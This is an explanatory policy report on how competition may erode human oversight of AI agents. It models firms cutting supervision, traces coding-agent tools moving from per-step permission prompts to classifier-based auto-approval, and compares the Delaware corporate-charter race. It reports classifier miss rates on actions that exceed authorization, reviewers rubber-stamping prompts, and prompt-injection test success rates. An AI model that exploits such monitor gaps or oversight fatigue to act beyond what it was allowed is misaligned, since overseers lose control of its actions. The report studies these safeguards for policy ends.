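# Minimum standards against a race to the bottom in human oversight of AI agents

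## How competition can wear down human oversight, and what a minimum standard does

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps, with little or no human input between steps. Human oversight of an agent means that people with the necessary time, skill and authority watch, approve, correct or stop what it does. Oversight costs money and slows the work, so a company that sells or uses agents can undercut its rivals by doing less of it. If the rivals do the same, the result may be a race to the bottom, in which each party lowers a standard because others might, until all have a lower standard than they would have chosen together. The usual remedy is a minimum standard, or floor, which is a binding rule that sets the least that everyone covered must do and lets anyone do more.

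Governments set minimum standards for wages and car exhaust long before companies sold AI agents. Some minimum standards stop a race to the bottom, but others only shift competition to a place, a party or an aspect of conduct that the rule does not cover.

### What overseeing an agent involves

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an employee who gives an agent photos of receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and files the claim in the company's system. If the system flags the hotel bill for exceeding a nightly cap that the agent has no record of, the agent stops and asks whether it may fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. It continues once it has an answer.

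The employee can approve each step or approve a whole plan at the start. Someone can also watch the log while the agent works, stop the agent partway, or check the claim afterwards. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four levels of oversight. At the strictest level, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval at significant moments, such as a payment or a change to a database, and the person can take over at any time. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database. At the loosest, nobody approves anything, though someone may audit the actions later.

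For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers, 12 of them at one large company, about how they oversee coding agents. The developers did much of this work before the agent wrote anything. They wrote instructions, listed forbidden actions, worked out a plan with the agent and split the task into small pieces. Afterwards they read and tested the code, but few watched the agent as it ran. One developer who did catch an agent going wrong found that correcting it midway seldom helped, and that the only fix was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, and users of coding agents have since moved further from approving each step towards automatic approval.

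### Time, wages and speed

The most obvious drawback of human review is delay. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a review in which the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and only then resumes. An agent that works in minutes can spend most of its time waiting. IMDA reports that Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built agents to fill in security questionnaires for a financial institution in Hong Kong, cutting the job from more than 100 hours of manual work to 15 minutes. If a person then spent two hours checking the answers, the job would take nine times as long as without the check. That is still far less than the original 100 hours, but a rival that skips the check delivers in 15 minutes.

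*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has good figures from one software company on how AI adds to reviewers' work. It followed 802 developers whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the pool of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier size, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Changes written with AI took about 20 percent longer to get through human review than comparable ones. The company kept pace by letting more changes skip human review. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that got an automated review rose from about 19 to about 84 percent.

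Effective oversight takes more paid hours than the approvals alone, which raises wage costs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who approve one prompt after another stop paying attention, and that long use of agents erodes the skills a supervisor needs. Their remedies include enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, shifts for long-running jobs and regular practice at the work without AI. These all take staff time and produce nothing a customer would notice. Better tools reduce the cost somewhat. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people reading the usual long record of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects, and a redesigned display helped them find errors faster. Still, IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent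 workflow impractical at scale, so any realistic rule has to require human checks only at selected points.

A firm that cuts supervision saves money immediately, while any resulting harm may appear much later, if at all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term oversight saturation for the state in which agents work faster than their reviewers can check, and warns that it can last a long time before a failure gets through. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The missing human review may have been worth little, but He and colleagues don't conclude this, because reversals and quick repairs are coarse measures that miss slower damage. Either way, the firm's customers would have seen more output and no obvious loss of quality.

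### Two races under one name

People use "race to the bottom" for two different contests. Firms compete for customers by reducing supervision, and governments compete for firms by weakening rules or putting less effort into enforcing them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, combines both into one risk called competitive dynamics, in which the racers are "AI developers or state-like actors". This category is adequate for listing risks but too broad for choosing remedies, because a national minimum standard can end the race among a country's own firms without affecting the race among governments. It can even start a race among governments, since a neighbouring country can then attract firms by not having the rule.

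The two contests reinforce each other. One expert in the survey observed that race dynamics increase lobbying for deregulation. The tension also appears within single laws. In a November 2025 proposal to simplify the EU's AI Act, the European Commission describes the Act as aiming both to get more AI developed and used in Europe and to keep people's health, safety and basic rights well protected.

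Researchers disagree about how strong the race among governments is. The political scientist Daniel Drezner calls it a myth, arguing that governments answer to voters as well as investors, that regulation often costs too little to make a firm move, and that large markets have bargaining power. Davies and Vadlamannati found that developing countries do compete on labour standards, though more through weak enforcement than through the text of their laws.

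### Two firms decide whether to supervise

A numerical example makes the race among firms clearer. Suppose two firms sell agents that handle insurance claims, and each firm's payoff is its profit for a year, in millions. All the payoffs that follow are made up for illustration; nobody has measured them.

If both firms supervise their agents, each earns 10. If both cut supervision, each saves on wages but earns only 7, because prices fall, mistakes multiply and customers trust the whole trade less. If only one firm cuts supervision, it becomes cheaper and faster than its rival and earns 12, while the rival still pays for supervision, loses customers and earns 3.

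| A firm's own payoff | Rival supervises | Rival cuts |
|---|---|---|
| It supervises | 10 | 3 |
| It cuts | 12 | 7 |

In the table, a firm whose rival supervises its agents gets 12 by cutting supervision and 10 by keeping it. If the rival cuts supervision, the firm gets 7 by cutting and 3 by supervising. Each firm therefore does better by cutting, whatever its rival does, so both cut and get 7, when both would have got 10 by supervising. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes the race among AI companies in the same terms: all of them invest less in safety than they would prefer, and their relative positions barely change. This outcome doesn't require any firm to be cynical. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study, links competitive pressure to shorter governance timelines inside AI developers, and argues that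 ethical oversight can lose influence even where the commitment to it is sincere.

This result depends on the order of the four numbers in the table. If customers could spot an unsupervised agent and avoided it, a firm that cut supervision alone might earn 9 instead of 12, and two supervising firms would have no reason to change. If both firms earned 11 when both cut, they would prefer less supervision, and the case for a rule would have to rest on harm to other people, which the table leaves out.

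Without a law, a promise not to cut supervision doesn't help by itself, since each firm still gains 2 by breaking it. Competing repeatedly might help. Suppose the firms meet every year, and each will cut supervision for good once the other has. Cutting then gains a firm 2 this year and loses it 3 in every later year, so the firm does worse by cutting if it values next year's profit at more than 40 percent of this year's. But each firm has to notice when the other cuts, and supervision happens in private. One expert in the survey of 272 proposed that AI developers form a mutual insurance company, police each other through it and set minimum standards for the industry. That would provide the needed inspection if every developer joined.

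The game also treats supervision as one decision by one company. In practice the developer, which builds a general AI model, and the deployer, which adapts it or puts it to use, each decide part of it, and there is a two-stage model for that case. (A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models.)

### How large a penalty has to be

A rule could require supervision and fine any firm that cuts it. The expected penalty for cutting, *e*, is the chance of detection times the fine. Cutting supervision then brings a firm 12 − *e* if its rival supervises and 7 − *e* if its rival also cuts.

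If its rival supervises, a firm does better by supervising when 10 exceeds 12 − *e*, which means *e* is above 2. If its rival cuts supervision, the firm does better by supervising when 3 exceeds 7 − *e*, which means *e* is above 4. Supervising is therefore the best choice whatever the rival does only when *e* is above 4. The threshold is higher against a rival that cuts because, before *e* is subtracted, a firm that supervises alone gives up 4, while a firm that cuts alone gains only 2.

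With a fine of 20, the chance of detection decides the matter:

| Chance of detection | *e* | Rival supervises: supervise or cut | Rival cuts: supervise or cut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 10 or 10 | 3 or 5 | Rule fails |
| 15% | 3 | 10 or 9 | 3 or 4 | Either outcome is stable |
| 25% | 5 | 10 or 7 | 3 or 2 | Both supervise |

At 10 percent, cutting supervision is never worse for a firm than keeping it, and is better if the rival cuts. The rule therefore fails if the firms have any doubt that their rival will supervise. At 25 percent, the rule works even if the firms don't trust each other.

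When *e* is between 2 and 4, each firm prefers to do what its rival does, whether that is supervising or cutting supervision. A firm should supervise if it puts the chance that its rival supervises above (4 − *e*)/2, which is one half when *e* is 3 and three quarters when *e* is 2.5. Because the choice depends on what firms expect of each other, the same law with the same fine can secure compliance in one industry and fail to in another. In this range, a regulator may increase compliance more by publishing who complies than by raising the fine a little, and a single well-known case of a firm cutting supervision without punishment could lead all the others to cut it too.

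A government that wants to attract firms can make the minimum standard ineffective without a parliamentary vote by dismissing some inspectors and leaving the law and the fine unchanged. If detection falls from 25 to 10 percent, *e* drops from 5 to 2, which is too low to maintain the standard.

Poor supervision is also harder to detect than, say, an unpaid wage. An inspector can confirm that somebody clicked "approve" but will struggle to confirm that the person was thinking. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's action and how long they take, because very few rejections or very quick answers may mean that they are approving actions without checking them. Once a rule relies on these figures, firms have a reason to produce figures that satisfy it. Compliance targeting means doing exactly what a rule measures and no more, even if the firm used to do more or the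 rule misses its purpose. In the game, a firm that hires someone just to click "approve" pays almost nothing for supervision and is never fined.

### When firms want the rule, and when they lose from it

Without the rule, each firm earns 7. With a rule that works, each earns 10 minus *c*, the cost of the documentation, audits and reports that compliance requires on top of the supervision itself. Both firms gain as long as *c* is below 3. If *c* is 1, each earns 9, so both firms have an interest in asking the government for a rule that binds them.

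A firm that cuts supervision may also skip the paperwork. Then only the honest firm bears *c*, and both thresholds rise by that amount. With *c* at 1, they become 3 and 5, and the 25 percent chance of detection that worked before is now barely enough. What follows assumes that every covered firm bears *c*, whether or not it supervises.

Both firms also have to believe that the rule will be enforced. Suppose the first firm thinks it has a 25 percent chance of being caught if it cuts supervision, and the second thinks the chance is 5 percent. The second firm expects an average penalty of 1, which leaves it with 11 if it cuts supervision and 10 if it doesn't, so it cuts. The first firm keeps supervising and earns 3 before compliance costs, less than half of what it earned before the rule. Grey and Segerie point to the drug industry as one where the threat is credible. Regulators refuse approval,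 courts award damages, and doctors and patients avoid medicines without a safety record. Writing in September 2025, Grey and Segerie found little of this in AI, where customers struggle to judge safety at all.

If the first firm's compliance cost stays at 1 but the second's rises to 4, the first still gains from the rule, going from 7 to 9, while the second falls from 7 to 6 and will oppose it. Such differences are realistic. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank, estimated that a new quality management system under the proposed AI Act could cost a company €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain, and stressed that only a company without such a system would bear the full cost. An established firm may already have one, but a start-up probably doesn't. For scale, an early study for the European Commission, as summarized by the information service DataGuidance, estimated that all the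 proposed requirements together, including human oversight, would cost about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17 percent of the investment in it.

Rivals can also need different amounts of supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help was only 0.3 points apart. To reach the same reliability, one needed 39.2 percent human review and the other 29.6 percent. Under a minimum standard that required a given level of reliability, the first system's owner would have to do about a third more review than its competitor.

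The other change returns both compliance costs to 1 and adds a third firm that the rule does not cover, because it is too small or based abroad. This firm cuts supervision and takes customers from the other two, whose payoff for supervising drops from 10 to 3, or 2 after compliance costs. The fine still deters them from cutting supervision, which would leave each with 7 − 5 − 1 = 1. So both firms obey but lose business to a competitor that has cut supervision, which gives them good reason to lobby for repeal. Smaller losses can also make the rule a bad deal for them. If each covered firm loses *L* in business, and the payoff without any rule stays at 7, the rule leaves them better off only while *c* + *L* is below 3.

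### Floors and ceilings at different levels of government

Whether the third firm escapes depends largely on whether the rule applies where a company registers or where it sells. If the rule applies where a company registers, the company can register elsewhere, and governments that want registrations have a motive to loosen their rules. This is called the Delaware effect. If the rule applies where a product is sold, a foreign firm has to comply to reach the customers. When the market is large, running one supervised product everywhere may be cheaper than running two versions, and other governments can then adopt the strict rule at little cost to firms that already meet it. This spread of strict rules beyond the original market is called the California effect.

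A minimum standard can also become a ceiling, a limit that oversight does not rise above in law or in practice. A ceiling can arise in practice from the same incentives as the race, shown in the same table. A firm that supervises more than the rule requires pays for something its rival doesn't, which puts it back in the position of the lone supervisor. A legal ceiling comes from preemption, where a higher level of government's law displaces the laws of a lower one. If a national law on oversight preempts state laws, no state can require more than the national minimum. A savings clause prevents this by keeping lower governments' stricter laws in force.

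Firms that sell across a whole country have an argument for preemption that can be modeled in the game. If each state's separate paperwork costs 1, four states with their own rules raise *c* to 4, and companies that would have welcomed a single rule are worse off than with none. The actual total depends on how much the state rules overlap, because one log of approvals may satisfy several of them.

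## Coding agents: from approving each step to automatic approval

A race to the bottom presupposes that companies are supervising their agents less. Coding agents are the best place to test this, because their makers can count how often users approve, refuse and interrupt. Based on these counts, users almost certainly approve a shrinking share of the agents' actions manually. It is less clear how much real oversight has been lost as a result, and there is only weak evidence that competition is the cause.

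### How permission prompts work

A coding agent reads files, edits them and runs commands on a developer's computer. A permission prompt stops the agent before such an action and shows the developer what it is about to do, and the developer allows or refuses it. The developer may have to do this many times. Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026) describes tests of GitHub's Copilot agent in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, in which the agent stopped for approval nine times in one test and 13 in another.

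An allow-list reduces approval prompts by specifying commands that the agent may run without asking. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, VS Code automatically runs common commands that only read files but requires approval for commands that delete them. When prompted, a developer can allow the command once, for the rest of the session or permanently. A sandbox also reduces prompts by confining the agent to certain files and restricting its network access, so that it can work within those limits without asking. VS Code, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex all have a setting that turns off prompts altogether.

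The newest arrangement replaces the person with a second AI model, a classifier that allows or blocks actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. Actions that change nothing and edits inside the project folder go ahead unchecked. For most other actions, a quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders anything the first flagged. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

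### What the vendors changed, and when

GitHub gradually loosened Copilot's approval requirements. In June 2025 a Copilot user complained about clicking "Continue" like a full-time job, and Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, replied with a tip about an experimental setting that approves everything (Visual Studio Magazine, *Quick Tip for Faster Vibe Coding with Agentic AI in VS Code*, 2025). That September GitHub improved the rules for approving terminal commands automatically (GitHub, 2025). A February 2026 release let users turn on automatic approval of all actions from the chat box (GitHub, 2026). In March GitHub released a preview of Autopilot, a mode in which agents approve their own actions, retry after errors and continue until the task is complete (GitHub, 2026).

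Techzine's *VS Code 1.124 Autopilot enabled by default, smarter agents* reported a few months later that every user now had Autopilot. This meant that users could choose to turn it on, as Microsoft still lists manual permissions as the default for new sessions. Microsoft also lists a newer level at which an AI model checks each action and the user decides on any it doesn't approve.

Anthropic started later and went further. On 24 March 2026 it launched auto mode as a research preview for Team customers, and in *Auto mode for Claude Code* it advised them to keep using the mode in isolated environments. Auto mode reached the cheaper Pro plan in May (Anthropic, *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while large Enterprise customers still had to opt in for the time being (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default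 in Claude Code*, 2026). In October, Anthropic extended the default to most of its other Claude apps.

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, called Auto-review, in late April. Until then, Codex either asked a person about every action that would leave the sandbox or ran with no limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone under manual approval. The automatic reviewer refused seven, and three of those reached a person.

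Cursor, which makes a code editor, launched its own Auto-review a few weeks after OpenAI and made it the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its classifier blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7 percent of chats.

### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Among people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions (a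 turn is one stretch of the agent's work, from start to stop). Some of the rise in automatic approval may be due to selection, since people who stay for 750 sessions may have been readier to delegate from the beginning.

By June 2026, the settings had loosened further. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts off, and that 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command, and the share of users with one was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

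Users approved 97 percent of the permission prompts they saw. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without looking. The approval rate alone is not enough to show that, because most of what a coding agent does is harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of it. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, for example, approves about 99 percent of the requests it gets, but in a test by Trębacz and colleagues, it refused 90.3 percent of the invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

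A better test is to show people something they ought to refuse. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6 percent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than developers at work, because they were in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its own product. Even so, people reviewing commands on real projects would have to refuse several times as many dangerous ones to match the classifier.

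In its account of how it built auto mode, Anthropic called the mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who checks each action carefully. It reported that the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee had authorized. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepted in August that constant confirmation doesn't make people safe, but pointed out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier.

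University researchers found similar habits among users of many different agents. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 64 percent often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without looking closely. The figure was 61 percent among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67 percent among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers working on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than others did for six of the seven types of action. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the percentages are rough.

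Review of the finished code may be declining as well. Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index of public GitHub projects, tracks how many accepted agent-written changes had a human reviewer. In the larger projects, the share fell from 55.7 percent of 230 changes sampled in May and early June 2026 to 45.5 percent of 268 sampled from mid-July to mid-August. Chance alone would seldom produce a drop that large, but the mix of agents and projects may have shifted between the two samples. Review rates also varied by agent, with 79.5 percent for GitHub Copilot, 32 percent for Codex and 13.3 percent for ZCode, the lowest in the index.

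### Fatigue, better models and watching instead of approving

Fatigue from repeated prompts has the most direct support of any explanation for why people miss dangerous commands. Anthropic's testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Part of that drop may be because hasty testers got through more prompts, so a firmer test would vary the number of prompts at random. However, Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans and 3 percent of single permission requests, which suggests that they still exercise judgment when the question seems worth it.

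Better models could also explain the change, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less checking. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, recalls reading every prompt extremely carefully and often refusing, then delegating more with each new model. Anthropic's internal figures are consistent with this explanation. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

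Other data fit this explanation less well. The longest turns in Claude Code grew steadily across model releases, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. If better models were the whole reason, autonomy should have jumped with each release. People should also have relaxed most on the simplest tasks, where agents are most reliable. But when Anthropic examined how other companies' agents used its models, it found some human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67 percent on complex ones. The gap may exist because long tasks have too many steps for anyone to approve each one. To isolate the effect of the model, a vendor could give a new one to a random half of its users and compare how closely the two halves check their agents' work.

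Anthropic favours the explanation that experienced users have switched from approving steps to watching the agent and stepping in. The rise in interruptions fits this explanation, as does the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which 57 percent of developers said they watch the output and intervene when needed. Much of the code that agents write is also changed or dropped. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 sessions in which only 44 percent of agent-written code survived into the final version.

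But developers mostly step in to get the work they want, and much less often to prevent harm. In the survey, 65 percent intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task and 34 percent because it was about to run a risky command. Anthropic found that the most common reason for interruptions was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32 percent. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also did not make up for it with other safeguards. Wu and colleagues tested 110 pairings of a development activity with a safeguard and found no significant link in any. Only 20 percent of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

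Interruption counts also don't show whether anyone was watching the uninterrupted turns. An experienced user who interrupts 9 percent of turns may have watched the other 91 percent closely or not at all. Planting visible errors in some turns would show how often users are watching.

### Whether competition is the cause

Vendors are open about wanting speed. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) lets administrators drop one human approval because it "slows down the feedback loop", and says that they may want this "despite the risks". OpenAI says approval prompts cause "large productivity costs". Anthropic advertises that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes, although the keenest users may have been the first to adopt it. A vendor without rivals would also want a faster product, so these statements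 don't show whether vendors are responding to competition or simply improving their products.

Anthropic launched automatic approval in March, OpenAI in April and Cursor soon after. That order looks more like a race, but OpenAI had started its work before Anthropic's launch, though the launch may have hurried it along. OpenAI's public source code shows that Cunningham (2026), in *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, was already revising an experimental feature called "Automatic approval review" on 9 March, 15 days before Anthropic's launch.

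Customers could draw a vendor into a race to the bottom by asking it to remove approvals so that its tool is as fast as a competitor's. In *Zero-Approval "Fast Mode" for Iterative Agent*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user asks for an agent mode without approvals because Google's tool is slower than VS Code's Autopilot. This is one request, and it doesn't show that Google acted on it.

Some of the rivalry encourages stronger safeguards. Anthropic's August announcement compares auto mode with Codex on resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to make 720 attempts on each model. None succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Microsoft has kept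 manual approval as its default after three competitors introduced automatic reviewers, a choice that would put it at a disadvantage in a strong race to the bottom.

None of this shows that any vendor loosened supervision because a rival had. Competition may well have contributed, since removing an annoyance is a normal way to win customers. Fatigue with approval prompts and competition would then lead to the same product change. Separating the two would require evidence from inside the companies, such as a decision memo that cites a competitor's setting or records of customers leaving for a tool with fewer prompts.

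What a minimum standard should require depends on why people stopped approving each step. Where competition has removed checks that worked, as in the two-firm game, a rule can restore them. If users had already stopped reading the prompts, requiring a person to approve every action would mostly bring back approvals given without reading. Anthropic opposes such a requirement, arguing that it would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and wants regulators to ask whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and would gain from a looser rule, but the experiment with its testers supports the narrower point about approvals. The experiment's method could also give inspectors a better measure than the number of approvals. A regulator could have companies occasionally mix harmless imitations of dangerous requests in with real requests, and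 set a minimum share of the imitations that reviewers must refuse.

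## Corporate charters: Delaware and its rivals

US corporate law provides the longest record of a race among governments. A US company can choose which state's corporate law governs it without moving an office or a worker, and most large companies have chosen Delaware, which is how the Delaware effect got its name.

### How a small state sells its law

A company with headquarters in Ohio and factories in three other states can choose Delaware corporate law by filing incorporation papers in Delaware and paying a yearly franchise tax, a charge for being incorporated there. Delaware law then governs disputes between its managers and its shareholders, such as whether the directors may approve a deal with the chief executive's other business. Lawyers call this rule the internal affairs doctrine. It doesn't cover wages, pollution or product safety, which stay under the laws of the places where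 the company operates and sells. If the managers later prefer Nevada law, the company can reincorporate there without moving its factories. The board proposes the move, the shareholders vote and the company files new papers.

The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report* counts more than 2.28 million companies and other entities, more than twice the state's population. They include more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. The division took in about $2.05 billion in fiscal 2025. Franchise taxes and related fees typically supply 25 to 30 percent of the state's General Fund, according to Spotlight Delaware's *Civics 101 Special Series*.

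Delaware's dependence on franchise tax is part of its appeal to companies, Romano (2014) argues in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux*. Companies can trust the state to keep its law up to date because it needs the revenue. This dependence also gives them leverage over the legislature. Some scholars doubt that other states compete at all, since few of them charge high fees or try to attract outside companies. Romano replies that they compete defensively, revising their laws so that local companies don't leave for Delaware.

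### A race of laxity, or a race to the top

When the US Supreme Court struck down part of a Florida tax on chain stores in *Liggett v. Lee* (1933), Justice Louis Brandeis explained in dissent how states had come to drop their old limits on the size, purposes and debts of corporations. In the late nineteenth century New Jersey let companies own stock in other companies and do all their business elsewhere. New York, which was losing incorporations, loosened its own law in 1890, 1892 and 1901. In 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, modelled on New Jersey's act, because the company would otherwise have gone to New Jersey. By 1904 the seven largest US trusts were all New Jersey companies.

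In Brandeis's account, the large states still believed in their limits on corporations, but thought it futile to insist on them when any company could avoid them by incorporating elsewhere. He called the race one "not of diligence but of laxity". In his footnotes, he also gives the counterexample of Arizona and South Dakota, which offered cheap charters and attracted so many dubious companies that investors grew wary of anything incorporated there. Both states then lost favor with respectable companies too.

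In 1974 William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), argued that Delaware's legislature and courts favored managers over shareholders to attract incorporations. He argued that other states would follow in a "race for the bottom", and proposed federal minimum standards for corporations.

Ralph Winter answered in 1977 that Cary had left out the investors. If a state's law lets managers enrich themselves, investors pay less for shares in companies incorporated there. Raising money then costs those companies more, and they either fail or become cheap enough for a hostile bidder to buy. Either way, the managers lose their jobs. Managers who want to keep their jobs will therefore choose a state whose law shareholders like, and states that want the fees will offer it. Cary and Winter agreed that companies can move cheaply and that states want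 their money, but disagreed about whether managers' or shareholders' preferences decide where a company incorporates.

### What share prices have settled

If Cary was right, a company's shares should fall when its managers announce a move to another state. Researchers test this with event studies. They estimate how much the share price would have changed that day given the rest of the market, and treat the difference between that and the actual change as investors' reaction to the news. Romano reviews eight such studies, all from 2007 or earlier. All eight found a gain, which was statistically significant in five, though in one of those only for some of the moves. The average gain was 1.28 percent, or $128 million for a company worth $10 billion.

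Companies often change their state of incorporation as part of a larger plan, such as a series of acquisitions, so investors may have been responding favorably to the plan rather than the move. Romano checked this in an earlier study and found no significant difference in investors' reactions to moves that accompanied different kinds of plan.

These results make it hard to maintain that the typical move harmed shareholders, but they don't settle whether competition among states is good for shareholders overall. Managers propose a move and shareholders approve it, so the studies cover moves that already looked attractive. The studies also compare a company's new state only with its old one. If every state had grown lax, a move from a very lax state to a slightly stricter one would still raise the share price, and shareholders might have done even better under Cary's federal minimum. Finally,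 event studies measure only the effect on shareholders, whereas Brandeis worried about the power of giant companies over workers, small shops and towns.

Laws against hostile takeovers are the hardest evidence for Winter's side to explain, because they protect managers from the threat that is supposed to discipline them. Over forty states have such laws. But Romano points out that managers of local companies usually asked for them, and that legislators worried more about losing local jobs than about losing franchise fees. Delaware passed its law late, and it was milder than most. When Pennsylvania passed an unusually harsh law, share prices fell, institutional investors pressed managers to opt out, and most of the state's listed companies did.

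The federal government also limits how far a race among states can go. Roe (2003) argues in *Delaware's Competition* that Delaware's main competitive pressure comes from the federal government, which takes over an issue or threatens to if it is big enough.

### Senate Bill 21

In January 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate cases, cancelled Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla, a decision the Delaware Supreme Court later reversed. Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas in June 2024. A year after the Chancery ruling, news broke that Meta was thinking of leaving too. *Texas and "DExits"* (O'Quinn, 2025) reports that Governor Matt Meyer then held a virtual meeting with lawyers who had represented Meta, Tesla and others, and that a state senator introduced Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) two weeks later. The bill bypassed the council of Delaware lawyers that normally drafts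 changes to the corporate code, and Meyer signed it on 25 March 2025.

SB 21 changed three things that matter to a powerful shareholder:

- **Deals with a controlling shareholder.** To protect such a deal from challenge, a company previously needed approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders. As Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains, either one is now enough, except when the controller is taking the company private.
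- **Who counts as a controller.** Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), a shareholder without a majority, or the right to install one on the board, must hold at least a third of the votes and have real managerial power. Musk held about 22 percent of Tesla.
- **Access to records.** Shareholders who suspect wrongdoing can generally inspect only listed documents, such as board minutes and papers. Bloomberg Government's *Delaware Corporate Overhaul Signed Into Law by Governor* (2025) reports that the bill was meant to restrict access to directors' texts and emails.

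In May 2025, Delaware's rivals Texas and Nevada passed their own laws, described in *The Delaware Paradigm, Part Three* (Chekroun, Bansal and Bansal, 2026). Texas wrote into statute the courts' traditional deference to directors' business decisions, and let companies require a minimum shareholding before a shareholder can sue on the company's behalf. Nevada narrowed the duties of controlling shareholders. Both states let companies waive jury trials in internal disputes.

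SB 21 is a very clear case of a state loosening its rules to keep companies. In *Governor Meyer Calls for Swift Passage of Senate Bill 21* (2025), the governor's office praised Delaware's "ability to move swiftly to meet market demands" and said the franchise contributes more than a third of the state budget. It also described protection for independent directors as a key request from business leaders. Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the act for the state, says supporters stressed the need to protect franchise revenue.

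The loosening did not necessarily hurt shareholders. Defenders of SB 21 argue that the Court of Chancery's rulings had become vague and too hard on controlling shareholders, and that the legislature was restoring a balance. Delaware also refused to loosen every rule. Another 2025 amendment in effect stops companies from forcing shareholders' securities claims into private arbitration, and the SEC's chairman publicly expressed disappointment with it.

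The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld SB 21 on 27 February 2026. It decided that the legislature had the power to pass the law, which is little evidence of the law's merits. Some supporters and some critics favored a compromise that would have let each company choose whether to adopt the new rules in its charter. This would have produced better evidence, because investors could have priced the choice. The legislature instead applied the rules to every Delaware corporation.

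### Who left and who stayed

*DExit Trends*, by Jetley and Mulford, has the most careful count, which covers listed companies worth at least $250 million. Of about 3,600 such companies in the US, 33 left Delaware and five moved in between January 2024 and 1 July 2026. Twelve of the 33 left in the first half of 2026, more than twice the average pace of the previous two years, so SB 21 has not stopped the departures.

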